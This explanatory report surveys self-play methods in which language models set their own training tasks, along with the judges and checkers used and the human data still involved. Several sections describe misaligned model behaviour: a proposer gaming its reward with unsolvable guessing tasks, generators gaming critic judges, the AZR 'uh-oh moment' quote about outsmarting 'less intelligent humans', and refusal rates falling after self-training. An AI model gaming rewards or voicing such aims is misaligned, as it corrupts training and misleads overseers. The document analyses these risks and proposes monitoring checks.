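*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation of why a system like this could keep going. It models theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. The conjecturer takes random steps from known theorems to their neighbours, and the prover trains on what the conjecturer finds. If the network is well connected, and the trained prover meets certain assumptions about what it can prove, the set of proved theorems grows exponentially.

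This result concerns the number of theorems, which is easy to increase. After proving that 17 × 24 = 408, a system can move on to 17 × 25 = 425 and continue indefinitely. Real systems also tend to produce artificially complicated theorems, and in the last part of their paper Chen and Li respond by proposing a measure of how diverse the conjectures are and a conjecturer that tries to increase it. *LeanConjecturer* calls a related problem the "triviality trap", in which a statement is correctly formed but of no mathematical interest.

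Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what its writer intended. For example, any theorem about all whole numbers that are both even and odd is easy to prove, because there are no such numbers. The contradiction is obvious in a short statement, but an expert may need some time to find one spread across several long conditions. So a builder who uses a proof checker should still read the theorems, though they don't need to read the proofs.

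### Tools combined with a majority vote

Most mathematics problems in ordinary language come with neither tests nor a formal statement. *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) handles them by using a majority vote, as R-Zero does, and giving the solver a Python interpreter. WIRED attributed the project to Salesforce, Stanford and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, but the current version of the paper lists Google and a company called Recursive Superintelligence instead of Salesforce. Most of the authors, including the first, are at Chapel Hill, so the project is weak evidence of interest at big labs.

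Two agents start as copies of the same base model. The curriculum agent writes problems, and the executor agent answers each one ten times. While answering, the executor can run Python code and use the result as it continues reasoning. As in R-Zero, the most common answer becomes the target, and the curriculum agent gets the highest reward when half the answers match it.

Agent0 adds a bonus for problems that lead the executor to run code, up to four times per answer. It also gives problems with a split vote less weight in the executor's training, because their targets are less reliable.

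Python checks less here than it does in AZR, because it prevents arithmetic mistakes but not misunderstandings of the problem. For example, a word problem might ask how many eggs are unbroken in 17 boxes of 24 if every box has three broken eggs. The right answer is 17 × 21 = 357. If the executor subtracts only three eggs in total, Python will calculate 17 × 24 − 3 = 405, and if most of the ten attempts contain the same mistake, 405 becomes the target.

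Xia and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models for three rounds and averaged their scores on seven maths tests:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Base model with Python | 44.2 | 53.2 |
| Agent0, round 1 | 51.9 | 55.1 |
| Agent0, round 2 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| Agent0, round 3 | 52.5 | 58.2 |

The abstract reports an 18% relative improvement in maths, from 49.2 to 58.2. But access to Python alone raised the untrained model's score by 4.0 points, so training added about 5 points. For the smaller model, training added 8.3 points, nearly all of them in the first round. On three tests of general reasoning, the larger model's average rose from 29.6 to 36.7. With Python, the untrained model's average was 31.2.

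Agent0 also beats AZR in the paper, by 5.6 points in maths on the larger model. However, the AZR scores are the same as those in Liu and colleagues' SPICE paper, where the models were probably tested without an interpreter. Some of Agent0's lead may therefore come from using one.

In an Agent0 ablation that left the curriculum agent untrained, the larger model's maths average was 46.8, below its score before any training. In AZR, leaving the proposer untrained lowered the score by only 1.4 points. The checker could explain the difference, since a badly written problem in AZR wastes some time, while in Agent0 it can split the vote and teach the model a wrong answer.

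Xia and colleagues' example problems make this easy to believe. One from the first round is a proof problem, so it has no final answer to vote on. One from the third round involves a circle divided into 2,023 equal arcs, with the two ends of one arc coloured red and blue and two opposite points both coloured red. Because 2,023 is odd, no two of the dividing points are opposite each other. Xia and colleagues present these examples as evidence that the problems become more demanding. They also report that the executor from round 1 solved 64% of the first round's problems but only 51% of the third round's. The score would fall if the problems became harder, but also if more of them made no sense.

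People wrote no problems or answers for Agent0. Their main contribution after pretraining was a prompt containing a list of mathematical fields and instructions for the curriculum agent to act as an expert writer of competition problems and produce problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. This approach takes little human work and suits problems with short answers, where the main risk is a calculation error.

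### Answers taken from documents

For history, medicine or law, a builder can take the answers from existing texts. In SPICE, a Meta system that Liu and colleagues describe, one model again plays both roles. As the Challenger, it reads a passage from a web document and writes a question and answer based on it. As the Reasoner, it sees only the question and answers it. A program then compares the two answers.

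In AZR and R-Zero, one model writes a question from memory and then answers it, so both roles know the same things. SPICE solves this problem by hiding the passage from the Reasoner, so the Challenger has information that the Reasoner lacks, even though they have the same weights.

The Challenger's reward depends on the variance of the Reasoner's results, which is the solve rate multiplied by 1 minus the solve rate:

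Challenger's reward = exp(−(variance − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02)

At a solve rate of 50%, the variance is 0.25 and the reward is 1. One success in eight gives a variance of about 0.11 and a reward of 0.37.

Training raised the average scores of four base models by 5.7 to 11.9 points. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B without documents. It scored 40.7, compared with 43.9 when trained with documents in the same experiment and 35.8 before training. So the documents account for about three points of the roughly eight-point gain, and self-play alone for the rest.

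The choice of documents mattered more than those averages suggest:

| Documents | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning texts only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Mathematical web pages only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

People therefore still decide what the model becomes good at by choosing what it reads. SPICE used 20,000 documents, with no ready-made questions or labels. That is a modest requirement for a company with a large archive, but the documents are human data by any ordinary definition. SPICE can also need a lot of computing, because the Challenger gets up to 1,024 attempts to produce a valid question from each document.

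Liu and colleagues say that document-based answers keep the checking tied to facts. This is true only if the document is right and the Challenger's answer reflects it accurately. The program compares the Reasoner's answer with the Challenger's without consulting the document, so if the Challenger takes a wrong answer from a passage, that answer is treated as correct.

A question can also be easier than it looks. In the paper's example of an advanced question, based on a passage about eclipses, an alien planet's moon and star have the same diameters as ours, and the model has to work out how far away the star must be for perfect eclipses. This takes a proportion and some careful division, but a model can skip the calculation if it recognises the right option, 149,600,000 km, as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. None of the other three options is a familiar astronomical distance.

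### A second model as judge

An essay, a business plan or a long research report may have no short answer to compare it with, but a second language model can still read it and score it. This works for any task that can be expressed in text, and each judgement takes only one more run of a model. The judge needs instructions about what counts as good, and its own standards come mostly from human writing and preferences.

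A judge's errors become more damaging as the tasks get harder. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 25% of the time, three quarters of the accepted answers are right. If harder tasks lower the solver's success rate to 5%, fewer than a third are right, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed. Rewarding a proposer more for difficult tasks pushes training in this direction.

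That calculation treats the judge's mistakes as random, which is optimistic. If the judge tends to accept long or confident answers, training will make the solver's answers longer and more confident, because such answers earn rewards.

Researchers disagree about whether the judge should learn too. *J-Zero* trains a Challenger, a Solver and a Judge together because a fixed judge may limit how far the solver can improve. In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement for Frontier Reasoning Data Synthesis* (2026), the system that writes reasoning tasks can revise its prompts, workflow and collection of task-writing skills, and can decide when to call the verifier, but it cannot change the verifier or the criteria for a valid task.

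A judge that cannot follow an argument cannot reward it properly, so a fixed judge probably limits how much the solver can improve. But if the judge and the solver change together, scores may rise only because the judge grades more leniently. A builder who trains the judge therefore needs a separate test that stays the same throughout training.

*G-Zero* (2026) uses no outside checker. A Proposer writes hints aimed at the model's blind spots, and a Generator learns to produce the better response without the hint. The paper concludes that models can improve using only their own internal feedback, "completely independent of human ground truth". This claim is too strong, because the system is built on a pretrained model. It is also unclear what would correct a persuasive but wrong hint.

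### BigBang-V1 and the test on real research

The most ambitious attempt in 2026 to combine these checkers is probably BigBang-V1, which a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two partner organisations released in August. According to the team's model card, reproduced in Interfaze's *BigBang V1*, they started from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and trained it on about 10,000 examples, all written by AI. The tasks are scientific and technical problems with solutions that formal methods, computation, simulation or specialist software can check.

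机器之心's *35B干赢万亿参数大模型！上交大AI开始给自己造题还能自我迭代了* (2026) ("35B model beats trillion-parameter models! Shanghai Jiao Tong's AI starts making its own problems and can improve itself") describes a system in which a generator agent writes and solves tasks. The generator is a coding agent, so it can also rewrite the program that produces the tasks, and it keeps notes on what failed. A critic agent then checks whether each example has a valid format and the tools ran properly. After that, it checks whether evidence supports the conclusions, whether the steps contradict each other, and whether the task requires real research.

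Like other judges, the critic can be gamed. 量子位's *当题库追不上模型，AI开始给自己出题* (2026) ("When question banks can't keep up with models, AI starts setting its own questions") points out that the generator may learn to get high ratings from the critic with tasks that look complicated but teach nothing useful. BigBang therefore has an outer loop, in which the team trains models on data from different versions of the task-writing program and tests them on real research tasks kept out of training. A "meta-critic" compares the improvement with the critic's prediction. If the critic rated a batch highly and the model did not improve, the system adjusts the critic's standards and the generator's strategy.

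Zhao and colleagues wanted to reward AZR's proposer in a similar way, by how much each task actually improved the model, but that would have taken too much compute. BigBang makes this practical by measuring the improvement for whole batches of data instead of single tasks.

The model card reports these scores:

| Test | Field | Before | BigBang-V1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
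| BrowseComp | Long searches | 67.9 | 76.5 | 83.4 |
| XBench | Long searches | 32.6 | 58.4 | 64.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Coding | 43.6 | 54.2 | 55.4 |
| SciCode-V-Sub | Coding | 56.5 | 68.6 | 90.2 |
| SciCode-V-Main | Coding | 26.6 | 50.0 | 78.1 |
| FrontierScience Research | Science | 11.9 | 46.2 | 40.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Science | 36.2 | 50.3 | 48.2 |
| BioMystery-HS | Science | 44.8 | 57.5 | 64.4 |
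| BioMystery-HD | Science | 2.0 | 15.7 | 13.7 |
| MLE-Bench (Lite) | AI research | 31.8 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| PaperBench (Code-Dev) | AI research | 30.7 | 53.6 | 50.4 |

These are large gains from 10,000 examples, and they extend to web search and software repair. BigBang-V1 leads DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on four tests, ties on one and trails on six, so the headline about beating trillion-parameter models overstates the results. On BioMystery-HD, the two models' scores are consistent with 8 and 7 right answers out of 51.

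Whether the model taught itself is less clear. The card does not name the model that ran the generator and critic agents. If it was a stronger model, BigBang-V1 learned at least partly by distillation, which has long been an effective way to improve small models. The starting model's scores also show that it was already a capable search and coding agent, so BigBang-V1 was not trained in the zero setting. Finally, the card has no result for training on 10,000 examples from a fixed task-writing program, which would show how much the self-improvement contributed.

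The outer loop needs real research tasks, so human material enters through the test as well as through pretraining. If those tasks resemble the benchmarks in the table, the loop will have steered the training data towards those benchmarks, and the scores will overstate how well the model does on other research.

### Web browsing and office work

Researchers are already trying WIRED's idea of using a model to judge results on long research reports based on web searches. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) trains a proposer, a solver and a judge together on open-ended questions, because earlier self-play agents could practise only on tasks with checkable answers.

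*Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) explains that long reports on open subjects are hard to score reliably, and that a single score for the whole report gives little indication of which steps deserve the credit. If an agent runs 30 searches, misreads one source and writes ten good pages with one false claim, it cannot use a score of 7 out of 10 to work out what to change.

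The better-documented systems use model judges in a more limited way. Bailey and colleagues used Lean to check the proofs and the Guide only to score practice problems, and people still had to correct the Guide repeatedly. BigBang's designers added their outer loop because they did not trust the critic alone. This is reasonable evidence that a model can help filter *tasks*, but there is much less evidence that it can be the only judge of *answers* over a long run. None of the systems in the table below practised on office chores.

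A builder could avoid some of the problem by splitting the checking between a program and the judge. Suppose the task is to book the cheapest train that arrives before noon and tell a colleague about it. A program can look up the booking and compare its price and arrival time with the timetable. It can also check that the agent sent one message to the right person and changed nothing else in the calendar. The judge then only has to decide whether the message is clear and polite, and a mistake there matters less. For searches for a single fact, such as a date or a name, a program can compare the agent's answer with a stored one.

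For whatever remains, people should mark a sample of the responses and compare their marks with the judge's. The sample has to include responses from late in training, because by then the solver may have learned to produce the kind of answer that the judge misjudges.

### The systems compared

The gains in this table come from different tests and starting models, so they do not rank the systems.

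| System | What decides that an answer is right | Starting model | Reported gain | Human material after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZR | Python's output | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 10.2 points in coding and maths | Prompts and one trivial program |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Tests from the repository | CWM-sft, 32 billion parameters | 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro | Fine-tuning of the starting model; real software with its tests and history |
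| Self-play with a Guide, by Bailey and colleagues | Lean | A prover with 7 billion parameters | A projected ceiling 7% above ordinary reinforcement learning | 3,323 target theorems, Lean's library, the Guide's instructions |
| Agent0 | The most common of ten answers, worked out with Python | Qwen3-8B-Base | 9.0 points in maths, of which Python access alone gives 4.0 | Prompts |
| SPICE | A match with the answer the Challenger drew from a document | Qwen3-4B-Base | 9.1 points in maths and general reasoning | 20,000 web documents and prompts |
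| BigBang-V1 | Scientific tools and a critic agent, adjusted by results on real research | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | From 8.6 points on BrowseComp to 34.3 on FrontierScience Research | Real research tasks, and whatever went into the starting model's post-training |

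## What to monitor when a model sets its own tasks

In ordinary RLVR, someone can read the questions before training starts. A full AZR run produces 96,000 proposed tasks, and the process doesn't require anyone to read them. Python checks only that the programs run and the answers match, so the model could pick up habits its developers would not have chosen, even if every metric they track looks fine.

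### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of the run that started from Llama 3.1-8B, the model was planning a new task. In its reasoning, it proposed an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" and gave the aim as "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this the "uh-oh moment".

"Absolute Zero" gives only this example and reports "several instances" of worrying reasoning from the Llama model. It does not give a rate, explain how the instances were found, or compare the trained model with Llama before training. By step 132, the run had produced about 50,000 responses for the updates, so several instances could be a tiny share.

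The prompt explains some of the wording, since it asks for a puzzle that demands deep reasoning, describes it as an I.Q. test and mentions a "test subject" who will have to solve it. A model with those instructions could easily write about outsmarting someone. The phrase "less intelligent humans" goes beyond the prompt, but this model was also prone to nonsense. The same passage mentions a machine-learning model called "Snippi" that it apparently made up. In another printed example, the Llama model writes that a variable contains "codecandide", a word that isn't in the program, and still reaches the right answer.

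The example therefore shows that a model can write such text during AZR training, but not that the training caused the text or that the model had any lasting aim. To test whether training caused it, researchers could give the same prompts to the untrained model and to several saved versions from the run, then count such passages in a few thousand responses from each.

The remark about humans is a reason for concern even if it meant nothing. The proposer's reward depends on the task, so if this task was valid and suitably hard, the update probably made the whole response more likely, including the remark. Zhao and colleagues do not report its reward.

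"Absolute Zero" lists as a limitation that it does not address how to manage a self-improving system safely, and concludes that the approach "still necessitates oversight due to lingering safety concerns". Earlier, it describes the goal as continuous self-improvement "entirely without human intervention". These statements are consistent only if "intervention" means supplying the tasks and answers.

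### Safety scores before and after AZR

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) published the first safety measurements in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" to mean that a self-improving system changes in unintended and harmful ways. They tested the four published AZR models built on plain Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They did not test the Llama model, so their results are not direct evidence about the "uh-oh moment".

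HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests, HEx-PHI 300 and SALAD-Bench about 21,000. The HarmBench and SALAD-Bench scores are the percentage of responses that a judge model considered safe. The HEx-PHI score is the percentage that a judge model considered less than fully compliant with the request. RedCode-Gen contains 160 requests for malicious code, and its score is the percentage refused.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
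|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Plain 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coder 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. Some of the drops are small enough to be chance. For example, the plain 7B model gave 18 fewer safe answers on HarmBench. But the same model gave over 1,000 fewer on SALAD-Bench, which is far too many to be chance. On RedCode-Gen, the smaller Coder model refused 50 requests before training and one afterwards.

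It is less clear what these models lost, because they started as base models, which had not had separate safety training. A base model may give a "safe" answer only because it rambles, and training can make its answers more usable. On RedCode-Gen, a model that writes irrelevant code has not refused, and AZR had just trained these models to write Python. A developer should still worry if a model becomes more helpful with harmful requests, whatever the reason. However, the study did not include models trained on human-written problems, so it cannot show that self-set tasks do more damage than ordinary RLVR.

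Shao, Ren and colleagues also ran AZR themselves for 200 steps on the two 7B models, testing them on HarmBench every 10 steps, and found that safety declined gradually. They then gave the published plain 7B model a short round of safety training, which raised its score from 59.5% to 62.75%. They describe this as a partial repair, but the remaining gap to the original 64.0% is only five answers.

Their results for SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, are more relevant to WIRED's idea of extending self-set tasks to web browsing and office chores. A separate model gave SEAgent tasks of increasing difficulty. After training on them, SEAgent completed an unsafe action in 55.3% of test cases, up from 39.5%. The share rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tests involving CAPTCHAs. The 140 cases were spread over ten categories, so the overall figure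 is more reliable than the figures for these two.

### Keeping safety training intact

A product would normally start from a model that already refuses harmful requests. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, tested three such small models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They trained each for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and, separately, with EVOL-RL, another self-training method. At the start, the models refused 96–99% of the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench test. By the end they refused about 70–75%, and most of the drop came in the first 200 steps. In a separate run of 5,000 steps, the Gemma model's refusal rate fell to 61%.

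This is better evidence of lost safety training than the results for base models, because these models had clearly learned to refuse. It still doesn't show that self-set tasks in particular were the cause. Liu, Fu and Ho cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

One of the two remedies compared adds a reward model that penalises unsafe outputs during training. Models trained this way kept more of their tendency to refuse unsafe requests, but their reasoning improved less.

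The second remedy, called circuit anchoring, acts on the model's internal activity. The researchers use a tool that breaks this activity down into many separate features, and find the 1–2% of features that contribute most to refusals. Training then maximises

self-training objective − λ × change in the safety features

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Refusals stayed above 95% with almost no loss of ability. On a larger Gemma model, for example, the average reasoning score was 64.6 with anchoring and 64.7 without.

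These results are impressive, with some caveats. When the researchers switched off the safety features in the Llama model, its refusals fell from 96% to 49%, so the features clearly matter, but about half of the refusals did not depend on them. Anchoring can also make a model too cautious. For the recommended setting, the paper reports only that the Llama model refused fewer than 18% of harmless requests, which could still annoy many users. The paper also gives two values for λ, 0.1 and 0.8, and the same unprotected score, 69.85%, for two different models, so its exact figures are harder to trust than the general pattern.

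Anchoring preserves behaviour that a model already has, so it helps little when AZR starts from a base model that doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests. Self-play can also train safety directly. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) has a model attack and defend itself, and revisit past failures to learn from them. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), which uses three roles, notes that balancing safety against usefulness remains difficult.

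### How a proposer can earn reward with useless tasks

Safety tests are a poor measure of whether the tasks are any good. AZR's proposer gets the highest reward when the solver usually fails but sometimes succeeds. The best way to achieve this is to write a problem just beyond the solver's ability, but there are other ways.

Suppose the proposer writes a program that starts with 17 and 24, scrambles them with 5,000 steps of arithmetic, and returns the remainder after division by 4. Python runs it almost instantly and always gets the same result, so the task passes every validity check. The solver cannot work through 5,000 steps within its length limit, so it guesses among 0, 1, 2 and 3 and is right about 25% of the time.

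A task whose answer the solver can only guess, with about a one in four chance of being right, earns the proposer about 0.65 on average when the solver makes eight attempts. That is almost the highest average AZR's rule allows. The proposer can keep earning this reward because practice won't improve the solver's guesses. The solver also gets rewards for lucky answers, so its training on these tasks is close to training with random rewards.

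Nobody has reported this trick in AZR, and one of the team's measures would probably reveal it. For each answer, the team computed 1 minus that answer's share of all past answers. If every task had one of the same four answers, each equally common, the average would stay at 0.75, but in the published run it kept rising.

Other systems need explicit defences. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) warns that a proposer rewarded for medium difficulty often produces ill-posed or unsolvable tasks that only appear to be of medium difficulty. It uses a filter that gives the proposer no reward for badly constructed tasks. Such a filter might still let the scrambling program through, because that program is well constructed. *G-Zero* subtracts penalties for length and repetition, because its proposer could otherwise influence the other model just by writing more.

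*Survive or Collapse* (2026) separates the proposer's reward from a "gate" that decides which tasks enter training. AZR's gate admits every valid task. *CompassPlay* (2026) changes the reward so that it depends on the direction in which a task moves the solver instead of how often the solver fails. In principle this is a better target, because a guessing game should not move the solver in a useful direction, but someone still has to choose which direction counts as useful.

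### Checks for a training run

| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test harmful and harmless requests before, during and after training | Fewer refusals, more harmful help, or too many refusals | Kinds of harm that the requests do not cover |
| Read a sample of the proposed tasks and the reasoning behind them | Common faults such as padding, repetition and guessing games | Rare problems, and tasks that look sensible but teach nothing |
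| Run all generated code in isolation | Attempts to delete files, use the network or exhaust the machine's memory | Bad habits in the model itself, and holes in the isolation |
| Keep a fixed test set written by people | Progress on self-set tasks that does not carry over to other problems | Skills outside the test, and questions the model remembers from pretraining |
| Set a stopping condition before the run | A slow decline that the team might otherwise excuse | Anything the other checks do not measure, and sudden changes between checks |

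In the safety tests, evaluators should count refusals and harmful compliance separately, because a model that answers a request for malware with useless code has neither refused nor helped. They should also test the requests in every prompt format that users will encounter. Shao, Ren and colleagues used Qwen's standard chat format rather than AZR's training format, and a model may behave differently in each. Training a second copy on human-written problems for the same number of steps would show how much of any decline comes from the self-set tasks.

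Reading 300 randomly chosen proposals gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects 1% of them, but only a 3% chance if the fault affects one in 10,000. A text search or a second model can check the rest for known warning signs. It also makes sense to read more of the proposals with the highest rewards, since a successful trick will show up there.

AZR's list of banned names is no substitute for isolation. Zhao and colleagues say they restrict modules such as `shutil`, which can delete whole folders, but their printed list omits it. They recommend a separate code-execution service for a safer setup. The checklist from Shao, Ren and colleagues adds hard limits on processing power, memory, network connections and file access. It is also useful to log blocked attempts, because a sudden increase would be a reason to read the tasks.

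Teams should not use the human-written test set to train the model or choose its settings. If a team runs AZR 20 times and keeps the version with the best score, that score will be partly luck. A second test set, used only once at the end, avoids this.

Training could stop after a five-point fall in refusals on two successive checks, or after 100 steps without improvement on the human-written test. The right numbers depend on the size of the tests and the intended use. Checks need to start early, since most of the decline in refusals that Liu, Fu and Ho measured had happened by step 200. The team should also save the model at each check so it can go back to the last version that passed.

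## How much human data AI companies still use

If self-set tasks were about to make human data unnecessary, the leading developers would probably be buying less of it. Instead, one large supplier took in more money from January to June 2026 than in all of 2025, nearly all of it from companies that build AI models. This does not settle the question, since a company may need less human help with coding and spend the savings on law or medicine. It also matters which kind of human data one means:

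| Kind of data | Example | What self-set tasks could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Text for pretraining | A web page that explains long multiplication | Very little so far |
| Problems and grading by experts | A lawyer writes a question about a contract and marks the model's answers | Problems and answers that a program can check |
| Environments for reinforcement learning | A copy of a shop's ordering system, with a program that checks whether an order for 17 boxes of 24 adds 408 items to the stock | The tasks inside the environment, but usually not the environment itself |

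AZR replaces human data only of the second kind, and its environment, the Python interpreter, was free and ready to use.

### When public text could run out

The best-known forecast for pretraining text comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate how much usable public text exists and when training datasets will reach that size. The current version of their paper, revised in 2024, starts from the web pages in Google's index:

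tokens = web pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

Multiplying 250 billion pages by 7,000 bytes per page and a quarter of a token per byte gives about 440 trillion tokens. Their central estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

They then adjust for quality and reuse. A lot of web text is poor, and they think developers can use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making the model much worse. But a model can learn from the same text more than once, which they treat as increasing the stock up to fivefold. For example, keeping a fifth of the text and multiplying by four for reuse leaves about 400 trillion tokens.

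The largest datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, they would reach about 330 trillion tokens in 2028, roughly the whole usable stock of human data.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published a revision in 2024 under the same title, *Will we run out of data?* According to Epoch AI's summary of it, the stock is about 300 trillion tokens, and models will probably use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The date depends partly on business decisions. Developers often train a small model on more text than is efficient for training alone, because a small model is cheaper to run. If they exceed the efficient amount by a factor of five, the stock lasts until 2027, but at a factor of 100 it would have lasted only until 2025.

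According to the summary, the 2022 forecast was that high-quality text would run out by 2024 (PBS gives the original date as 2026). Two findings then increased the estimated stock. Carefully filtered web pages were at least as useful as books and scientific papers, and models could reuse text several times with little harm. The forecast date moved by about four years after these findings and could easily move again.

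This estimate seems to be Epoch AI's latest, and Silicon Canals, a technology news site, was still using it in 2026. Qwen2.5's dataset of 18 trillion tokens was far below it in 2024, but outsiders can't easily check how close the largest datasets have come because the companies with the strongest models rarely publish their sizes.

Developers have also started to stretch the supply of human text by rephrasing web pages, as Trinity Large's data supplier did. Silicon Canals says the forecast describes diminishing novelty rather than a deadline, which fits rephrased text well.

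Training models on tasks they set themselves doesn't yet get around the shortage of human data. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that machine-written data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding, which are the areas where AZR works.

### What AI companies pay for

The most detailed public figures on expert work are for Mercor, a company that pays doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to teach and grade AI models. According to fundraising documents obtained by the technology news site The Information and cited in *揭秘Mercor* ("Inside Mercor") (周, 2026), Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. Of that, 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT and Claude. Mercor paid about two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

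That comes to about $410 million for human work in six months. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. Even if every contractor earned that much, the money would pay for about a million hours of work, or roughly a thousand people working full time for half a year. Most contractors probably earn less, so the actual number of hours should be higher.

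In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation of October 2025. Foody (2026) argues in the announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. As Mercor's chief executive, Foody has an obvious interest in this being true, so Mercor's revenue is better evidence than his argument. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

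Foundation-model companies could spend more with Mercor even as their share of its revenue falls. Mercor expects less than a third of its revenue to come from these companies by 2030, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly earned 4.16 billion yuan in the first half of the year, more than in all of last year"). If the share falls from 91% to 33%, they will still spend more than they do now provided Mercor's revenue grows more than about 2.8-fold. Mercor expects to come close to that growth by the end of 2026, with annualised revenue of $2.8 billion.

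Spending is also a rough test of whether data has become the bottleneck. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that the top labs spent far more on computing than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the main constraint. It has not reversed. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Mercor's sales to all foundation-model companies in the same months were about $560 million, or 6% of that amount. Even if the whole market, which includes competitors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI, were ten times Mercor's sales, all the labs together would have spent less on expert data than Anthropic spent on computing.

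However, the test would miss a shortage that money can't fix. If no more good public text exists, developers have nothing to buy, so their spending on data stays low.

Figures for environments are much scarcer, and they mostly show what investors expect rather than what labs spend. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes a startup that builds environments for training and testing agents. The startup's backers include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor entered the same business in July 2026 by buying Deeptune, a startup in which Mercor's chief executive had already invested (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

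Some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback for certain tasks, since a program can check whether the agent completed the task. People still have to build the ordering system and decide what counts as a correct order, but only once. A model could then set itself thousands of tasks in that system. Self-play SWE-RL already does something similar with existing software projects. This is probably the most realistic way for self-set tasks to spread in industry, and it would mostly change what people contribute rather than remove the need for them.

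### The "era of experience"

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the best-known case that human data will matter less. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They predict that AI agents will learn mainly from the results of their own actions, and that the data from this experience will eventually far exceed the human data used in today's systems.

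Silver and Sutton think developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will. They also argue that human data limits what a model can learn, because existing text cannot contain a theorem that nobody has found, and a human rater cannot reward a good strategy without recognising that it is good. They therefore want rewards to come from the consequences of a model's actions. For example, an expert can judge a cake recipe in advance by reading it, but having someone eat the cake and say how it tasted is more informative.

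They also argue that synthetic data generated by any fixed method will soon be too easy for an improving agent, so the data has to improve along with the agent. AZR's proposer is an attempt to do this, and Python's output provides a reward from outside the model, though a rather narrow one. Another of their conditions is that agents should keep learning from a stream of experience that lasts months or years. AZR does not meet this condition, because it stops learning after 500 steps.

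"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof as its main example. This DeepMind system, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more while working with a proof checker. This is strong evidence that AI can learn mostly from data it generates itself in formal mathematics, where a program can check every step. The paper's suggestions for other fields are less developed. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. But people write and mark exams, so the tutor's reward would still depend on human judgement.

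Silver and Sutton accept this. In a footnote they write that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", and elsewhere they suggest that a little human data could support a lot of independent learning. This prediction is more modest and more plausible than the one their paper's title suggests.

Physics World reported that Silver, in a talk in Heidelberg, compared today's AI to a student cramming for an exam and the new kind to a baby exploring its surroundings. AZR combines the two approaches, since it starts from a model trained on human data and then learns by experimenting.

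Investors have put a lot of money into the idea. Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a seed round reported to be about $1 billion. 陈 (2026), in *95后清华助理教授让AI自我进化，不到半年融资4亿* ("Tsinghua assistant professor born after 1995 makes AI evolve by itself and raises 400 million in under half a year"), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists others:

- Recursive Superintelligence, the company that also appears in the Agent0 paper, raised $650 million in May 2026 at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Its founders include Richard Socher and Yuandong Tian.
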